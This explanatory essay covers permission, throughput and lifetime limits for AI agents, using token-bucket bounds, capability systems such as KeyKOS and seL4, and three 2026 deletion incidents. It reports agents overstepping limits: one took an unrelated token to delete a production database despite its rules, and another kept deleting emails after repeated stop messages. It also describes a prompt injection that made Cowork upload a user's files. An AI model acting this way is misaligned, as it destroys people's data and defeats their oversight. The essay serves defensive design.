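# Permission and rate-limit design for AI agents: limiting access, throughput and lifetime

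## Access, throughput and lifetime: what each limit bounds

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as running commands, editing files and calling other companies' online services. Permission and rate-limit design means deciding what an agent may do on real systems and building the checks that enforce those decisions. Designers set three main limits. The access scope is the set of operations an agent may perform and the resources it may perform them on. A throughput limit caps how many actions the agent may take, in total or in a given time. A lifetime limit sets when the agent's authority, credential or run ends.

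For example, a company might use an agent to clean up its cloud jobs. Engineers forget some of the jobs they start on rented machines, and these jobs and their leftover disks cost money every day. Once a night the agent lists the jobs, stops the idle ones and deletes their scratch disks. Its access scope covers only those three operations in the engineers' test project. Its throughput limit allows ten actions at once and then one a minute. Its credential expires after sixty minutes.

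Each limit stops something that the other two would let through. If the model misreads a name and tries to delete the disk under the customer database, only the access scope blocks it, because a single action in the first minute is within the throughput limit and the credential hasn't expired. If the model wrongly concludes that every job in the test project is idle, it has permission to stop any of them, and without a throughput limit it could stop thousands within the hour. If an attacker copies the credential from a log file and tries it three weeks later, slowly, on test disks, the access scope and throughput limit would allow it, but the credential will have expired.

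The company could choose these settings one by one, or assign the agent a trust level, a single score or tier that sets several limits together. A tier 2 agent might be allowed to work in the test project for one hour, at up to one action a minute. A tier 3 agent might be allowed to work in the production systems for a full day, at up to ten actions a minute.

### Where the right to act comes from

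Most programs run with ambient authority, meaning they have the rights of whatever account they run under. If an engineer starts the tidying agent from her own account, the agent only has to name a disk and ask to delete it. The system checks whether she is allowed to delete that disk and, if so, deletes it. If she can also administer the customer database, so can the agent, although nobody decided that it should.

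The alternative to ambient authority is a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes it as a ticket that, when presented, is incontestable proof of authority. An agent that holds capabilities for twelve scratch disks can delete those twelve, but it can't delete the customer database just by knowing its name. Capabilities also help a program that works for several parties keep their rights separate. Under ambient authority, one party can trick the program into misusing another's rights, a fault called the confused deputy.

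An agent usually proves its rights with a token, a digital credential that it presents with a request. Some tokens are close to capabilities and cover one operation on one resource. Others stand for a whole account, so whoever holds the token can do whatever the account can.

An agent that hands part of its work to a helper should be able to pass on only some of its authority. This is called attenuation, and it can narrow authority but never widen it. For example, the tidying agent might give a helper the right to delete four disks during the next ten minutes. Revocation is withdrawing authority before it expires. Both appear in *How we contain Claude across products*, which describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, confines its own agents. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, the user's credentials stay in the computer's keychain. The virtual machine that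 runs the agent's code gets a narrower token for that session, which can be revoked without affecting the user's own credentials.

Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that if an owner withdraws access to a file while somebody is using it, letting that person finish may be unacceptable, but cutting them off at once may severely disrupt their work. The same dilemma arises when an owner revokes an agent's access while it is moving data between two disks. Expiry can also interrupt the agent, but everyone knows in advance when it will happen. Saltzer and Schroeder also distrusted schemes that save time by remembering the result of an earlier authority check, because that result may be out of date. A token valid for an hour stores such a result. Unless the service checks each request against current permissions, a right that the owner withdraws in minute five remains usable until minute sixty.

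A sandbox is an environment that enforces an access scope from outside the program, blocking it from files, networks or processes beyond that scope. The sandbox has to limit what a program can do as well as where it can connect, as Anthropic learned from an outside report about Cowork. Instructions hidden in a file, together with an attacker's key, led the agent to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own address, which Cowork needs to work. Anthropic concluded that allowing an address is better understood as granting access to every function reachable there.

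That attack was a prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads so that the agent will act for someone other than its user. The tidying agent is also exposed, since anyone who can write a job description can put an instruction in it. The limits therefore have to hold whatever the model tries to do.

An approval is a decision by a person, or by an automated checker in their place, to allow one proposed action. Requiring approval can catch a bad action that falls within the agent's permitted scope, if the person reads the request. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and it attributes this partly to fatigue, with people paying less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, because careful users would also approve most requests from an agent that mostly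 proposed sensible actions.

### The token bucket

A common throughput limiter is the token bucket, which holds a supply of tokens, uses one for each call and refills at a fixed rate. Network engineers use it to hold a sender to an average rate while allowing short bursts, as the textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* explains. This section calls the tokens "permits" because they are unrelated to the tokens used as credentials. A bucket with a burst capacity of B permits and a refill rate of r permits a minute works as follows:

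1. The bucket starts full, with B permits.
2. New permits arrive at rate r. Once the bucket holds B, any further permits spill over and are lost.
3. Each action takes one permit out.
4. If less than one permit is left, the limiter delays the action until a whole one has accumulated, or refuses it.

Another option the chapter gives for step 4 is to mark the excess traffic and let it through. For an agent, this would amount to an alert, which may be useful but doesn't limit anything.

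The ceiling follows from bookkeeping. Let N(t) be the number of actions the agent has taken by minute t. By then the bucket has held its B starting permits plus at most rt new ones (fewer if some spilled). Every action used one permit, and the stock can never fall below zero, so

N(t) ≤ B + rt.

If the agent's authority ends at time T, it can take at most B + rT actions. The tidying agent has B = 10, r = 1 a minute and T = 60 minutes, so its limit is 10 + 60 = 70. To reach 70, it must take ten actions at the start and then one on every minute, with the last at the moment of expiry. Permits that arrive when the agent already holds ten are lost. If it sits idle for the first half hour, it loses thirty permits and can take at most 10 + 30 = 40 actions in the time left.

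Without the lifetime limit, the maximum number of actions keeps rising, to 1,450 after a day and 10,090 after a week. If the rate limit is removed instead, the agent can take any number of actions before the deadline. TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a September 2026 report based on a developer's since-deleted Reddit post, describes a coding agent's cleanup that removed about 55,550 files, some 48,000 of them live working files. The cleanup took under two minutes, so a one-hour expiry would have made no difference.

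The tidying agent's bucket would have allowed twelve deletions in two minutes if it counted deletions. If it counted commands, a single command that emptied the whole folder tree would have used only one permit. Network engineers have a similar problem with packets of unequal size, and the chapter describes their solution, which is to count bytes. The equivalent for an agent is to count each file or disk it touches.

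The bound also assumes one bucket that lasts as long as the agent's authority does. N senders with a bucket each can send N times as much, so a tidying agent that starts ten helpers, each with its own full bucket, has a ceiling of 700 actions. Restarts also raise the ceiling, since six ten-minute sessions that each begin with a full bucket allow 6 × (10 + 10) = 120 actions in the same hour. The bucket should therefore belong to something the agent cannot multiply, such as the task or the customer's account.

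Designers can also require each action to get a permit from both of two buckets. The chapter uses one bucket to limit the peak rate and another to limit the long-run average. For the tidying agent, a second bucket that applied only to deletions would be more useful. If it held three permits and gained one every twenty minutes, at most six of the seventy actions could be deletions.

### What the count leaves out

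B + rT counts actions and doesn't measure the harm each one does. Let h be the greatest harm that any single permitted action can do. If harms simply add up, the total is at most h(B + rT). If a wrongly deleted scratch disk costs ten dollars to rebuild, the tidying agent can do at most 700 dollars of damage in a night, which a company might well accept.

The access scope largely determines h, the loss one action can cause, while the throughput and lifetime limits determine the number of actions. If h alone is more than the company could bear, rate limits and expiry can't make the design safe unless they allow no actions at all. This usually happens when an action is irreversible. PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, lost its production database and volume-level backups in April 2026 to one call by a coding agent, according to the founder's account in Raj's *Claude's AI agent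 goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*. A company can lower h without changing the agent's permissions, for instance by keeping deleted disks recoverable for a week.

The assumption that harms add up is a weak point. Reading a password file or sending a web request does little damage by itself, but reading the file and then sending a request can leak the password. A designer who rates each operation separately will therefore set h too low.

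A lifetime limit bounds when the agent may act but does little to limit how long the effects last. The tidying agent could schedule a job for next month or create a new credential in minute fifty-nine, if its access scope includes either operation. Anthropic warns of a related problem with agents that keep notes between sessions, where an injected instruction that gets into the notes comes back every time the agent starts.

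### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

The argument over fine or coarse controls is much older than AI agents. *Security Design Principles* (2012) traces it to the Multics time-sharing system, whose security Saltzer described in 1974 with a list of five design principles. He and Schroeder expanded the list to eight in a longer version of the article the next year. Four of the eight apply directly to agent limits, but they do not all favor the same choice.

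Under least privilege, the best-known principle for limiting access, every program and every user should work with the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason is that a program with few rights can do little harm by accident or error. A second reason is that fewer programs need auditing when somebody misuses a right. The principle concerns what a program may do, but it can also apply to how often and for how long. An agent that needs to delete disks for five minutes has more privilege than necessary if it keeps that right all day. This favours setting each limit to fit the task.

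Separation of privilege means that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one. If different people, programs or organisations hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. For agents, this favours having the cloud provider enforce the access scope while a separate gateway counts the actions, so that a bug in one does not disable the other. The analogy is imperfect because a two-key lock needs both keys every time it is opened, whereas a rate limit does not stop the first bad action. Requiring an approval on top of a permission is closer to what Saltzer and Schroeder meant.

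Economy of mechanism, however, favors setting an agent's three limits together. A protection mechanism should be as simple and small as possible because its errors are hard to notice in normal use, when nobody attempts the access it should forbid. Finding such errors takes line-by-line inspection, which is feasible only for a small design. If each limit has five possible settings, separate control allows 125 combinations. A ladder of five trust levels, each fixing all three limits, allows only five, which a security team can examine with some care.

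Psychological acceptability means that the people who configure and use the controls should be able to apply them correctly and routinely. They will make mistakes if they have to translate a protection goal into a very different language. Suppose an administrator thinks "this agent is fine on test machines". If she has to express that as a list of operations, a refill rate and an expiry time, she could get any of the three wrong. If she can pick a tier called "test machines only", she has just one choice to get right. A tier called "trusted" would be worse than "test machines only" because she cannot tell from the name which limits she is raising.

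Saltzer and Schroeder thought the principles were most useful as warnings, not absolute rules. In their view, a design that violates one deserves careful review but may still be sound.

### Separate limits or one trust level

One argument for separate limits is that some tasks don't fit a single ranking of permission tiers. An auditing agent may need to read every system in the company for a month without changing anything, while a repair agent may need to overwrite the customer database once, within five minutes. Neither clearly deserves the higher tier, and a tier broad enough for both would give each agent rights it doesn't need. A single tier also ties the limits together, so someone who raises the auditing agent's tier because its run is taking longer than expected may unintentionally widen its access.

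Defenders of a single trust level can reply that most agents in a company fall into a few familiar kinds, and that unusual ones can have their own tier. They can add that separate limits give no protection if busy administrators leave them all at the most generous setting. They can also argue that in an emergency, lowering one number tightens everything at once, so nobody has to remember which of three settings matters.

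The two positions can be partly combined, because limits can be set together and enforced separately. A single trust level can set all three limits, with an independent mechanism enforcing each one, and an administrator can override one limit for an unusual task. A bug in the rate limiter then leaves the access check working, but a wrong trust level still makes all three limits wrong. How much that matters depends on how often the trust level is wrong, compared with how often people would get three separate settings wrong, and on how many real tasks need a combination of limits that no trust level offers.

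## Three deletions by AI agents, and which limit would have helped

The case for replacing three separate limits with one trust level depends partly on whether the same limit would prevent different real failures. In three incidents described publicly in 2026, an AI agent deleted things somebody still needed. Each agent held valid credentials for everything it deleted, so the existing access checks allowed the deletions. A cap on deletions would have prevented most of the loss in two of the incidents and none of it in the third.

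### Two hundred workloads in ninety seconds

*Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026), by a member of Anthropic's continuous integration team, describes an agent that was supposed to clean up after itself on a shared computing cluster. The agent used a command to select the workloads (jobs running on the cluster) that it judged no longer useful, then deleted them. One stage of the command returned nothing, which removed the filter, so the command matched every workload. Within 90 seconds, the agent had deleted about 200 workloads belonging to roughly 20 engineers. Some were long training jobs that may not have saved their progress, so the amount of lost work is unknown.

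The agent used Malhotra's own token, and he had the right to delete all 200 jobs. He was unlikely to do so by accident, because someone deleting jobs by hand would probably notice unfamiliar names after the first few. The token had been safe partly because he worked slowly, and the agent worked faster.

Malhotra proposes giving the agent a budget that covers how much it may do, how quickly, what it can undo by itself and who will notice. He argues that the obvious fix, taking away the agent's permission to delete, only moves the problem, because sooner or later the agent will need to make a legitimate deletion and a person will have to press Enter for it.

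The most concrete part of the budget is a limited allowance of disruptive actions that refills over time, like a token bucket. An agent needs no approval while it stays within the allowance, and nobody has to request wider access when the allowance runs out.

The cap has to count deletions separately from other calls. Suppose the cluster had instead limited all calls to 100 a minute, with a burst of 100. By the bound B + rT, the agent could have made 100 + 100 × 1.5 = 250 calls in 90 seconds, enough for all 200 deletions. It was deleting about 133 workloads a minute, only 33 more than the refill rate, so the burst allowance would have lasted three minutes, enough time for 400 deletions. A general limit has to be this loose because it must also allow the agent's many harmless calls, such as listing jobs and reading logs.

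If the cluster allowed 20 deletions an hour, counted separately, an agent working at the same pace would reach the cap after nine seconds, and 180 of the 200 workloads would remain. Malhotra estimates that a rate limit would have stopped the loop after "a few tens" of deletions.

The rate limit slows large cleanups. An agent with 100 stale jobs to remove can delete 20 at once but needs another four hours for the remaining 80. That delay hardly matters overnight, but it could hold up an engineer who needs the machines by noon.

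The cap also doesn't fix the broken filter. If the agent keeps trying as its allowance refills, it will delete the other 180 workloads over the next nine hours. The cap stretches the accident from 90 seconds to nine hours, which helps only if somebody notices in time.

### What to count, and who can go over the cap

After the incident, a neighboring team built a check that the cluster runs before each deletion. It sets a fixed hourly limit on deletions for each kind of resource in each namespace, which is a named section of the cluster. Counting by kind lets a team set higher limits for resources that are easy to replace. Counting by namespace lets it allow an agent more deletions among its own workloads than in a namespace that many people share, as Malhotra recommends.

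However, if each namespace has its own counter, the limits add up. The 200 workloads came to about ten per engineer. If each engineer had a namespace and the check allowed 20 deletions an hour in each one, the agent could still have deleted everything. With a cap of three per namespace, it could have deleted 60. A second counter for the agent's total across all namespaces would bring the limit back to 20, but it would add one more number to set.

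People sometimes have good reason to exceed the cap, so the team's check has a bypass. The bypass doesn't work inside an agent session, so an agent can do routine cleanup on its own but has to ask a person to run the command for a very large one.

### Noticing mistakes and undoing them

Malhotra adds alerts on aggregate activity, which he calls tripwires. His example is an agent that investigates failed test jobs. One infrastructure fault made dozens of jobs fail with the same error, and the agent opened a separate investigation for each. Every investigation looked reasonable alone, but the hourly count rose so far above normal that a tripwire paged the on-call engineer. The team then added written guidance to look for a shared cause first, and the agent opened fewer redundant investigations when the pattern came back.

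An alert alone would have come too late to stop the cleanup agent, because an engineer could hardly have read it and reacted within 90 seconds. With the cap of 20 also in place, the engineer would have had hours to respond.

Malhotra's "undo test" determines how much freedom an agent has to take an action, based on whether it can restore the previous state by itself and how bad the damage would be if it got the action wrong. If the agent can undo the change and the damage is acceptable, the system logs the action and lets it proceed. Otherwise, somebody else must approve the action, and the system records the reason for approval. Deleting another engineer's running job fails the test.

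Turning on a new feature for internal users passes this test. The agent may raise the feature from zero to 100 percent of staging and internal traffic, watch for bug reports and turn it off again. It can only propose a release to customers, because the release itself needs a separate production key.

Some mistakes are also much easier to see than others. CI teams often skip tests that fail when nothing is wrong with the code. If an agent wrongly turns a skipped test back on, builds fail and a person can easily skip it again. But builds can keep passing if the agent wrongly skips a working test, while a bug moves towards production. Malhotra's team lets the agent turn tests back on, but only the on-call engineer may skip them. A single permission to "edit test status" couldn't allow one action without the other.

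The undo test is still necessary when the effects of an action are visible. The engineers who owned the 200 lost workloads could presumably see the loss easily, but seeing it didn't restore their training jobs.

### A name the agent can't change

All these counters depend on identifying who made each request. If the agent can write its own name in a request, it can use up the allowance for "Sachin" and then continue as "Sachin two" with a full allowance.

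Each agent session runs beside a proxy, a separate program that handles all its outgoing calls. The proxy holds the real credentials and adds a preset identity and a session number to each call. When the agent starts a job, the cluster labels the job with that identity, and any further jobs it starts inherit the label, so an agent that launches ten helpers still has one allowance.

The same label can narrow the agent's access, and Malhotra lists ownership checks among the controls that can use it. The agent was cleaning up after itself, so a rule that it could delete only workloads with its own label would have protected all of the other engineers' work, even with the filter missing. The rule would barely have hindered this agent. It wouldn't suit an agent whose job is to find workloads other people have forgotten, so the cap would have to provide most of the protection in that case.

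### One call at PocketOS

A single call deleted the production database of PocketOS, a car-rental software company. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The company's founder and its hosting provider, Railway, have each published an account, and the two agree on how the deletion happened.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes a deletion at founder Jer Crane's company. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where the company tries out changes. It ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to send Railway a single request to delete the volume. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.

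Writing for Railway, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token covered everything in the account. Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately, as it would have for any automated script with a valid token.

A rate limit wouldn't have prevented the deletion, which took one request, although Crane complains that Railway had no rate limit or cooldown on destructive operations. The general limits in Railway's *Public API* now run from 100 requests an hour for free customers to 10,000 on the Pro plan, and any of them would allow a single request. Even a cap of one deletion a year would have permitted this one, whether the company set the cap by hand or from a trust score.

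Narrower access could have prevented the loss, but Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether it was available. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token effectively gave administrator access. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the screen for creating one didn't make the right choice obvious.

Railway's current documentation supports part of each claim. A customer can limit a token to one workspace, or to one environment within a project. These scopes restrict where the token works. The documentation describes user-approved permissions only for OAuth, which lets a user authorize an outside application. A token limited to the staging environment would have kept the agent out of production. But a token for managing the live site's domains has to work in production, where an environment scope alone wouldn't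 allow domain changes while blocking volume deletion.

A token limited to domain operations would have blocked the call. Creating such a token takes some extra care, and the script will need a new one if it later has to do more.

A lifetime limit might have worked too, even though the deletion took only nine seconds. Railway described the token as long-lived. If it had expired an hour after Crane created it, it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it in the file. Expiry protects well against old credentials that an agent finds by accident, but not against a fresh one that its operator gives it. The drawback is that somebody has to log in again before changing a domain.

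Railway now steers AI tools toward a connector that uses short-lived tokens and leaves none on disk. Abdelwahab says the connector's predefined set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because an agent can still choose the wrong tool from the set.

### Making the deletion reversible

Railway already had a remedy that required no change to anyone's permissions. Since August 2025, customers had been able to restore a deleted volume within 48 hours (Railway, *Restore Deleted Volumes*, 2025). This worked for volumes deleted through the dashboard but not through the API. A week after the incident, Railway extended the same grace period to API deletions (Railway, *Undoable volume deletes*, 2026).

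With that change, the agent's call would still have taken the database offline, but Crane could have restored it himself. He contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so 48 hours would have given him ample time. Automated scripts that create and remove volumes all day can keep working as before. Railway has to store the data for two more days, which is a drawback for a customer who wants sensitive data deleted immediately.

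Recovery went much worse without such a button. More than 30 hours after the deletion, when Crane wrote his account, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. The backups seemed to have been deleted with the volume, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. He spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars.

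Abdelwahab later explained that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site. He says PocketOS got all its data back, and Tom's Hardware reported the recovery too. Crane's customers still had a weekend of disruption, and getting the data back depended on Railway's staff.

Crane also wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. He suggests, among other things, typing the volume's name, but an agent could do that as easily as a person if the API accepted the name as text. Approval through a separate channel, such as a message to the owner's phone, would be harder to bypass, but it would delay every script that routinely deletes volumes unless Railway required it only for production data.

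PocketOS had written rules against this kind of action. Cursor's instructions prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them, and Crane's project had its own safety rules. When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it listed the rules it had broken. He presents this as a confession. The explanation is good evidence that the model had access to the rules, but weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because the model wrote it afterward in answer to his question.

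### An inbox and a stop button out of reach

A written instruction also failed for Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research". In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an agent that ran on her Mac mini and took instructions by chat. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation. She had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to".

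This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier part of a long session to make room for more text. Yue says her instruction was lost in the process, but she wasn't certain this was the whole explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had tried to delete every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one.

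The agent began moving old mail to the trash in bulk. At 6:00 in the evening, Yue asked what it was doing, and by 6:03 she had sent three messages telling it to stop. The agent kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed the agent's processes. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails.

Read-only access would have saved all of the messages. Yue had asked for suggestions, which an agent can make without permission to delete. Gil Feig, a co-founder of the software company Merge, recommends read-only access for agents that summarize email in *Your OpenClaw agents can empty your inbox and leak your data*. He would remove the delete permission at the account level, so that the agent could not delete anything regardless of its instructions. Yue would then have had to delete the messages herself, or grant the agent short-lived permission to delete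 the ones she had picked. That is little extra work for one cleanup, but it removes much of the benefit of an agent that is supposed to keep an inbox tidy every day.

Enforcing approval in the mail tool would have kept more of the convenience. The tool could block every deletion until Yue had approved a list of messages, and then delete only those. Compaction couldn't remove this check, because it wouldn't depend on the model's context. However, Yue would have had to read a long list carefully.

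A throughput limit would have helped a good deal, though less than read-only access. With a cap of 20 deleted messages an hour, the agent would have removed about 20 emails in those first minutes. The cap would have had to count messages rather than commands. It would also have made the agent nearly useless for a big cleanup, because deleting 2,000 unwanted emails would take 99 hours.

Feig also advises users to replace "confirm before acting" with more exact wording, such as a ban on deleting anything until the user has seen and approved a list. Yue's instruction was already fairly exact. If her explanation is right, the agent lost that instruction and could have lost a better-worded one too. Afterward the agent apologized and saved a "hard rule" to its memory requiring it to get approval first, but that rule is also just a written instruction.

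There is some evidence on how well written instructions work as limits. Malhotra reports that a sentence of guidance in one of his team's files works about 80 percent of the time, which is useful for reducing duplicate investigations but not nearly reliable enough for deletions. Ramp Labs put a running budget counter in a coding agent's prompt, with a warning that going over the budget would fail the task. In more than 14,000 messages from several families of models, the agents never referred to the budget, and their average spending barely changed. The experiment tested only whether agents would use less computing, so it is weak evidence of how they treat an explicit ban on deletion, but it does suggest that showing a budget in the prompt is a poor substitute for tracking it outside the model.

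Yue's requests to stop had a similar weakness, since she sent them through the same chat as her other instructions. Days later, OpenClaw (2026) released a version that recognized more phrases as commands to abort, including two that Yue had sent, "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", although the release notes don't mention her. The phrase has to be the whole message, so her other attempt, "Stop don't do anything", might still count as ordinary conversation.

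A button on her phone that revoked the agent's access to the mail account would have been more dependable, because it wouldn't have needed the agent's cooperation or the right phrase. It would barely affect legitimate work unless somebody pressed it by mistake. It would have saved only the emails still in the inbox, so its value depends on how fast the agent was deleting. At the cleanup agent's pace of 133 deletions a minute, a person who takes three minutes to reach the button loses about 400 items. If the agent has used up its burst allowance and is capped at 20 deletions an hour, the same delay loses one item.

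## Capability operating systems: KeyKOS and seL4

Operating system designers had to limit programs with valid rights long before AI agents existed, and some of them started from capabilities. The idea goes back to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, which Habitat Chronicles (2017) describes as the likely root of all later work on capabilities. Two later systems, KeyKOS and seL4, also limit how much processor time a program may use, and both set that limit separately from what the program may access.

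### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Hardy later became senior architect at Key Logic, which developed KeyKOS. The fault arose as follows:

1. Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.
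2. The staff wanted statistics on how customers used the compiler, so they gave it permission to write files in its own directory, including a statistics file called STAT.
3. The same directory held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.
4. A customer who had learned that name told the compiler to put its debugging output in (SYSX)BILL.
5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which saw that the compiler could write in SYSX and opened the file. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

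The customer had no right to change BILL, but the compiler did. It had the customer's rights for the debugging output and Tymshare's rights for the statistics, but no way to specify to the operating system which rights to use.

Hardy found problems with the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output anywhere in SYSX, but somebody might have a legitimate reason to send it there. It could refuse BILL by name, but then a programmer would have to update the compiler whenever someone added another sensitive file to the directory. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose whose rights to use. That helped the compiler, but some other programs needed more than two sets of rights, and files weren't the only things that needed protection. At one point the rule for opening a file contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

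In a capability system, the compiler holds a capability for STAT and has no general right to write in SYSX. The customer gives it a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer who knows the name BILL but has no capability for it has nothing to give the compiler. The compiler uses one capability to write the statistics and the other to write the debugging output, so it never has to work out whose rights apply.

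Capabilities don't stop a program from misusing a right it properly holds, so the compiler could still fill STAT with useless data. Miller, Yee and Shapiro point out in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs. They add that a program can still become a confused deputy if it tries every key it has until one works.

The same limitation applies to the agent that deleted 200 workloads. If its job had required capabilities for all of them, it could still have used every one within 90 seconds. A separate mechanism has to limit how much a program does with its access.

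### Keys, meters and banks in KeyKOS

KeyKOS began running production applications on an IBM mainframe in January 1983. *KeyKOS Architecture* (Hardy, 1985) calls a capability a "key" and a running program a "domain". A domain can do only what its keys allow.

Two keys to the same object can carry different rights. A "sense key", for example, lets its holder read a whole collection of data without changing any of it. Any key the holder finds inside the collection is either weakened to read-only or replaced with a useless null key. This would suit an auditing agent, because no key it found there would let it write.

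Besides access, a domain needs a key to a meter in order to run. The meter counts down the processor time the domain uses. Each meter sits below another, in a chain that ends at a meter built into the system, and the time counts against every meter in the chain. Suppose a job has a meter with 60 seconds on it and starts ten helpers, each with its own 60-second meter below the job's. Together the helpers can use at most 60 seconds, because every second also counts against the job's meter. Giving each helper a separate token bucket would not impose this shared limit.

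When a counter reaches zero, the domain stops and KeyKOS calls the meter's keeper, a program that receives one key for refilling the meter and another for restarting the domain. The keeper can add time and let the work continue from where it stopped, which makes the interruption invisible to the domain, or it can leave the domain stopped. A token bucket, by contrast, refills automatically, whether or not the program is doing useful work. The drawback of a meter is that somebody has to write a keeper that can determine when more time is justified.

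A supervisor with the right key can also use meters to stop domains. A meter is valid only while it holds a key to a valid meter above it, so breaking this chain stops every domain below the break.

Storage comes from a separate object, the space bank, which Hardy calls a bank. A program with a key to a bank can allocate pages, which hold 4,096 bytes of data each, and nodes, which hold sixteen keys each. The bank records what it has allocated and can limit the total. A program can also create smaller banks under that one, each with its own limit.

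The holder of a key to the bank can make it reclaim every page and node that anyone has allocated from it. KeyKOS then replaces every key to them with a null key. Domains also consist of nodes, so programs built from the bank's nodes disappear along with their data.

A company could clean up after an agent by giving each run its own bank. Reclaiming the bank would remove any helper or scheduled job the agent had built from it, including one created just before the run ended. It wouldn't restore a customer record the agent had overwritten in someone else's storage.

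Hardy describes no expiry date for keys, but an administrator could build a lifetime limit from existing KeyKOS components. A "wait object" returns a message at a set time, and a program that receives the message could reclaim the bank. The administrator could then move the deadline without changing the agent's keys or meter.

This design makes setting up a program harder to get right, since a new domain has no meter until somebody installs one. But Hardy reports that his capability-based systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists, because capabilities replaced so many special-purpose mechanisms. His company sold KeyKOS, so he wasn't a neutral judge, though his experience is evidence against the assumption that separate limits always make a system larger.

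### Importance and urgency in seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, a small operating system core that leaves most services to ordinary programs. Researchers have formally verified how it isolates programs from one another in memory. Its capabilities originally covered memory and communication but not processor time, which it shared out by priority. A thread, the unit of running code that the kernel schedules, has a priority number, and the ready thread with the highest number runs next.

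In *Scheduling-Context Capabilities*, Lyons, McLeod and colleagues (2018) argue that this one number has to express both how important a thread is and how quickly it needs the processor. Their example is a drone. Its flight-control program might run ten times a second and have 2 ms to finish each time. The network driver needs attention much more often, so it must be able to interrupt flight control. But the drone can tolerate a few lost network packets, while a late flight-control calculation may be catastrophic.

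If the driver has higher priority than flight control, a bug that keeps it running can starve flight control of processor time. If it has lower priority, it responds too slowly. Neither ordering works, because the driver is more urgent but flight control is more important. Ranking an auditing agent against a repair agent by a single trust level creates the same problem.

Lyons and colleagues kept priority for urgency and created a new object, the scheduling context, to limit time. It has a budget C and a period T. A thread that holds a capability for the scheduling context may run for at most C in any stretch of length T, so its largest share of the processor is

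U = C / T.

A budget of 2 ms in every 10 ms gives U = 2/10, or 20% of one processor core. If the drone's network driver had this budget, it could interrupt flight control whenever it needed to, but it would use at most 20 ms of every 100 ms. Flight control needs 2 ms of every 100 ms.

The period matters as well as the percentage. A budget of 200 ms in every 1,000 ms is also 20%, but it would let the driver run for 200 ms without a break, and flight control would miss its deadline.

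seL4's limit is stricter than a token bucket with the same average rate. A bucket that holds 2 ms and refills at 0.2 ms per millisecond allows up to B + rt = 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 ms in the first 10 ms. seL4 returns time to a thread one full period after the thread used it, so a thread with a budget of 2 ms and a period of 10 ms can never use more than 2 ms in any 10 ms. If the thread runs for 1 ms at time 0 and another 1 ms at time 6, it gets the first millisecond back at time 10 and the second at time 16.

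A thread with an empty budget can't run, whatever its priority. The system's designer can let the thread wait for the next refill or assign a handler, which does much the same job as a KeyKOS keeper. If it has the authority, the handler might grant emergency time, kill the thread or cancel the request the thread was working on. Programs can create empty scheduling contexts from their own memory, but they need a separate capability to put time into one, so a thread can't raise its own limit without it.

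### Running on the client's budget

A program can easily evade its limit if it shares a service with other programs. A program limited to 20% of the processor could ask an encryption server to do heavy work, which would use the server's processor time instead of the program's.

seL4 lets a designer set up a server with no scheduling context. The server can't run until a client sends it a request along with the client's own scheduling context. It then runs on the client's budget and gives the scheduling context back when it replies. If the client's budget runs out halfway, other clients could get stuck behind the unfinished request, so a handler can cancel it and restore the server to a consistent state.

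Lyons and colleagues tested this with an encryption server and two clients that took turns sending it 4 MiB of data. When processor time was scarce, each client's throughput was almost exactly proportional to its budget. A company could apply the same rule to AI agents by charging a helper's calls to the agent that requested the work.

KeyKOS meters may suit agents better than scheduling contexts in one respect. A meter limits how much processor time a program gets but doesn't guarantee when, which Lyons and colleagues consider unsuitable for real-time work. Flight control, for example, gains nothing from 2 ms that arrive after its deadline, but an agent's hundred database calls are usually worth about the same an hour later, so a limit on the total is often enough.

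### What the extra control costs

Lyons and colleagues measured basic operations, in processor cycles, before and after they added scheduling contexts:

| Operation | ARM | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| Send a request and wait for the reply | 288 → 350 (21%) | 448 → 455 (1%) |
| Reply and wait for the next request | 313 → 339 (8%) | 431 → 450 (4%) |
| Respond to a hardware interrupt | 1,604 → 1,813 (13%) | 1,144 → 1,245 (8%) |
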